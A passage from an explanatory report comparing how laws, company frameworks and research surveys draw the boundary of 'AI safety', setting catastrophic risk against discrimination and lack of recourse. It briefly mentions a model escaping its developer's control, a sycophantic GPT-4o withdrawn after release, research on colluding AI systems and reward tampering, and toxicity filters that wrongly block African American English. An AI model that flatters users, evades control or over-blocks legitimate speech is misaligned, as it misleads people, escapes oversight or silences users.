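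Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to work together without agreeing on what it means. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under one title. Such cooperation can be fragile, and Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but in September 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with making weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Software that wrongly refused benefits to a million people would not meet this definition,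 even if many of them fell ill as a result.

Older laws cover many of the harms that SB 53 leaves out, usually without mentioning AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, bars American lenders from discriminating by race or national origin and requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Leila would have more grounds to challenge a refusal in the United States, though a bank could truthfully give her income as a reason and not mention the ethnicity check.

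The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers across most of the economy, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff followed people around shops, searched them or accused them in front of others. Many of these customers were humiliated but suffered no physical injury and lost no money. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

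The FTC has a broad remit but a fairly narrow idea of harm, so it would be a mistake to rely on it for every such case. To call a practice unfair, it has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Under its 1980 policy statement, emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count as a substantial injury.

### What makes an AI company act?

AI companies divide harms among several documents, and the document that covers a harm largely determines what happens when it occurs.

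Frontier safety frameworks can delay or stop a release. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racism, most of them deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory ethics committee review, and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Silva gives no example of either company holding back a product because of discrimination.

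OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities it tracked and left it to its usage rules and its guidance on model behaviour. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework alongside dangers such as weapons.

Usage policies, the rules that customers accept, cover particular sectors in much more detail. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, insurance, medicine and essential government services. Anthropic has had similar rules for law, healthcare and finance. These lists look similar to the EU's, but the customer has to carry out the safeguards. In Daniel's case, a check by an official with 12 minutes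 per claim might count as human review, and OpenAI would have little way of knowing how carefully the official had read the file.

Documents about model behaviour come closest to treating damage to moral judgement as a harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to avoid flattery and to help people reason for themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec told its models in 2025 not to be sycophantic. Companies can act on such harms without a formal threshold, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. But OpenAI acted after release, whereas a framework is meant to stop a dangerous model from reaching users.

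Researchers who advise on these frameworks also draw the boundary narrowly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) name inequality caused by biased outputs as one of the safety risks of advanced AI. But they base their analysis mainly on ISO/IEC's safety guide because, they argue, protecting life and physical integrity comes first. They add that the scope an organization sets early on determines which effects it emphasises and whom it consults. If a company leaves discrimination out of that scope, its later tests are unlikely to find any.

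### What do safety researchers study?

Two surveys published in 2026 compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Silva examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

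| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Safety research grew very quickly, but the share that mentions harm to people stayed at about 11%. The gap between 11% and 78% comes partly from the definitions. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally be classed as ethics, so it wouldn't raise the safety figure.

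Silva acknowledges this, and so also looked at how papers described racial harm, regardless of their class. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures themselves. For example, filters meant to remove toxic language can wrongly flag posts by speakers of African American English. A safety team that never checked for this could count the blocked posts as a success.

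Silva argues that the field decides what is a catastrophe and what is mere bias by whose harm is at stake. The counts fit that explanation but don't establish it, because most safety abstracts don't mention harm to people at all and so have little occasion to mention race. But that can't be the only reason race is so rarely mentioned. Of the 246 safety papers that do mention harm to people, at most two (under 1%) treat race as more than an incidental detail, compared with up to about 8% of the equivalent ethics papers.

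The typical safety paper in the survey was about a model's behaviour rather than extinction or injustice. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming or alignment training. Much of that work may help to prevent catastrophes, and some research on catastrophic risk never goes to these conferences, so the figure of 28 probably understates researchers' interest in such risks.

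The other survey found more common ground. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organizations and some individual researchers. They listed the risks that each field studies. One of them read every title and abstract and chose up to three risks for each paper, first from its own field's list and then from both lists.

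Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers studied data collection without consent, the use of algorithms to manage workers, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Safety researchers studied AI systems that collude, systems that improve themselves, and outsiders who tamper with the reward signals an AI agent learns from. Researchers in both fields worried about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, poor governance, undocumented data, and malicious use.

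Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of safety papers was becoming more like that of ethics papers. This may reflect shared concerns, but they warn that AI writing tools could be making all papers sound alike.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Silva put each paper in one class, which makes the fields look separate, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh let a paper count towards the risks of both fields. In both surveys, Daniel's problem, the lack of recourse against automated decisions, belongs to ethics. It hardly appears in the safety literature, so an office that consulted only safety researchers might never hear of it.

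### Who assesses, who pays and who can complain?

Each of these boundaries gives somebody a duty and leaves some victims with nobody to turn to.

| Rule | Who assesses the harm | Who pays | What a harmed person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK equality law | Often nobody until a person complains | The organization that discriminated, if it loses | Sue for damages |
| EU high-risk rules | The provider, and some users such as public bodies | The provider and the user | Complain to an authority and ask for an explanation |
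| EU code for general-purpose models | The developer | The developer | Nothing under the code itself |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | The developer, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Nothing under this law, unless they are a whistleblower |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company | Nothing |
| Company usage policy | The customer | The customer, who may lose the account | Report the customer to the company |

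Leila's best remedy comes from the UK's Equality Act, which is not an AI safety law. Under the Act, a court can award damages for injured feelings even if the claimant lost nothing else. The 700 applicants who earned too little for a loan could therefore claim, as well as the 300 whom the ethnicity check left worse off. But they would have to find out about the check first, and they normally have six months to sue. The remedy is of little use unless somebody inspects the software, and the Act doesn't require most private companies to do that.

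The EU has the reverse problem. Once the high-risk rules apply, Daniel could demand a clear explanation of the main reasons for the decision and AI's part in it. But the AI Act gives him no right to compensation, and its fines go to the state. New EU rules on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and allow compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability under these rules, so victims have to use other laws. European lawmakers have in effect treated psychological harm as a matter of product safety and kept moral harm separate.

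Liability can also fall on whoever is least able to prevent the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, says developers are too free to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. A clinic that buys transcription software may be liable when the software adds an invented treatment to a patient's record, even though only the developer could have found out how often the software invents things.

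### One body or many?

Kyle argues that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks while others deal with bias. There are also practical reasons to divide the work this way. Some of the institute's tests require secret knowledge about weapons, which few other bodies could be trusted with. Developers also work with the institute voluntarily, and they might show it less if it could fine them for discrimination.

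In evidence published by UK Parliament, one speaker argued that existing equality, data protection and human rights law applies to an organization whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. This view also supports a division of work in which the institute supplies technical understanding and the regulators enforce the law.

Some sectors have no regulator to enforce the rules. Computer Weekly reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it. The head of the equality regulator told the rights committee that lack of resources was the greatest obstacle. In another Computer Weekly article, Birtwistle listed the gaps as recruitment, employment, and large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax. A wrong decision in these areas can take away someone's income, and the Dutch childcare scandal happened in two of them, benefits and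 tax.

Separating safety from fairness can also hide problems that involve both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which one group works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other. Both teams could miss the harm from toxicity filters that silence Black users, because the safety team thinks the filters work and the fairness team may never see them.

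The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for one independent AI regulator that would monitor harms, set codes of practice, punish companies and be the main point of contact for anyone with a concern about AI. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and low-risk ones would face few requirements. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

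If one regulator held every responsibility for AI, a government that disliked part of its work could weaken all of it at once. In the UK, a minister removed bias from the institute's remit just by announcing the change, but this didn't affect Leila's right to sue under the Equality Act. The committee would address the risk to a single regulator by setting it up by law, so that a minister couldn't change its duties with an announcement.

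A smaller change might bring much of the benefit. Parliament could leave banks to the financial regulator and weapons tests to the institute, and require one body to take any complaint about AI that no other regulator covers. Daniel's complaint would be among the first, and the number of similar ones would show whether benefits offices needed their own regulator.
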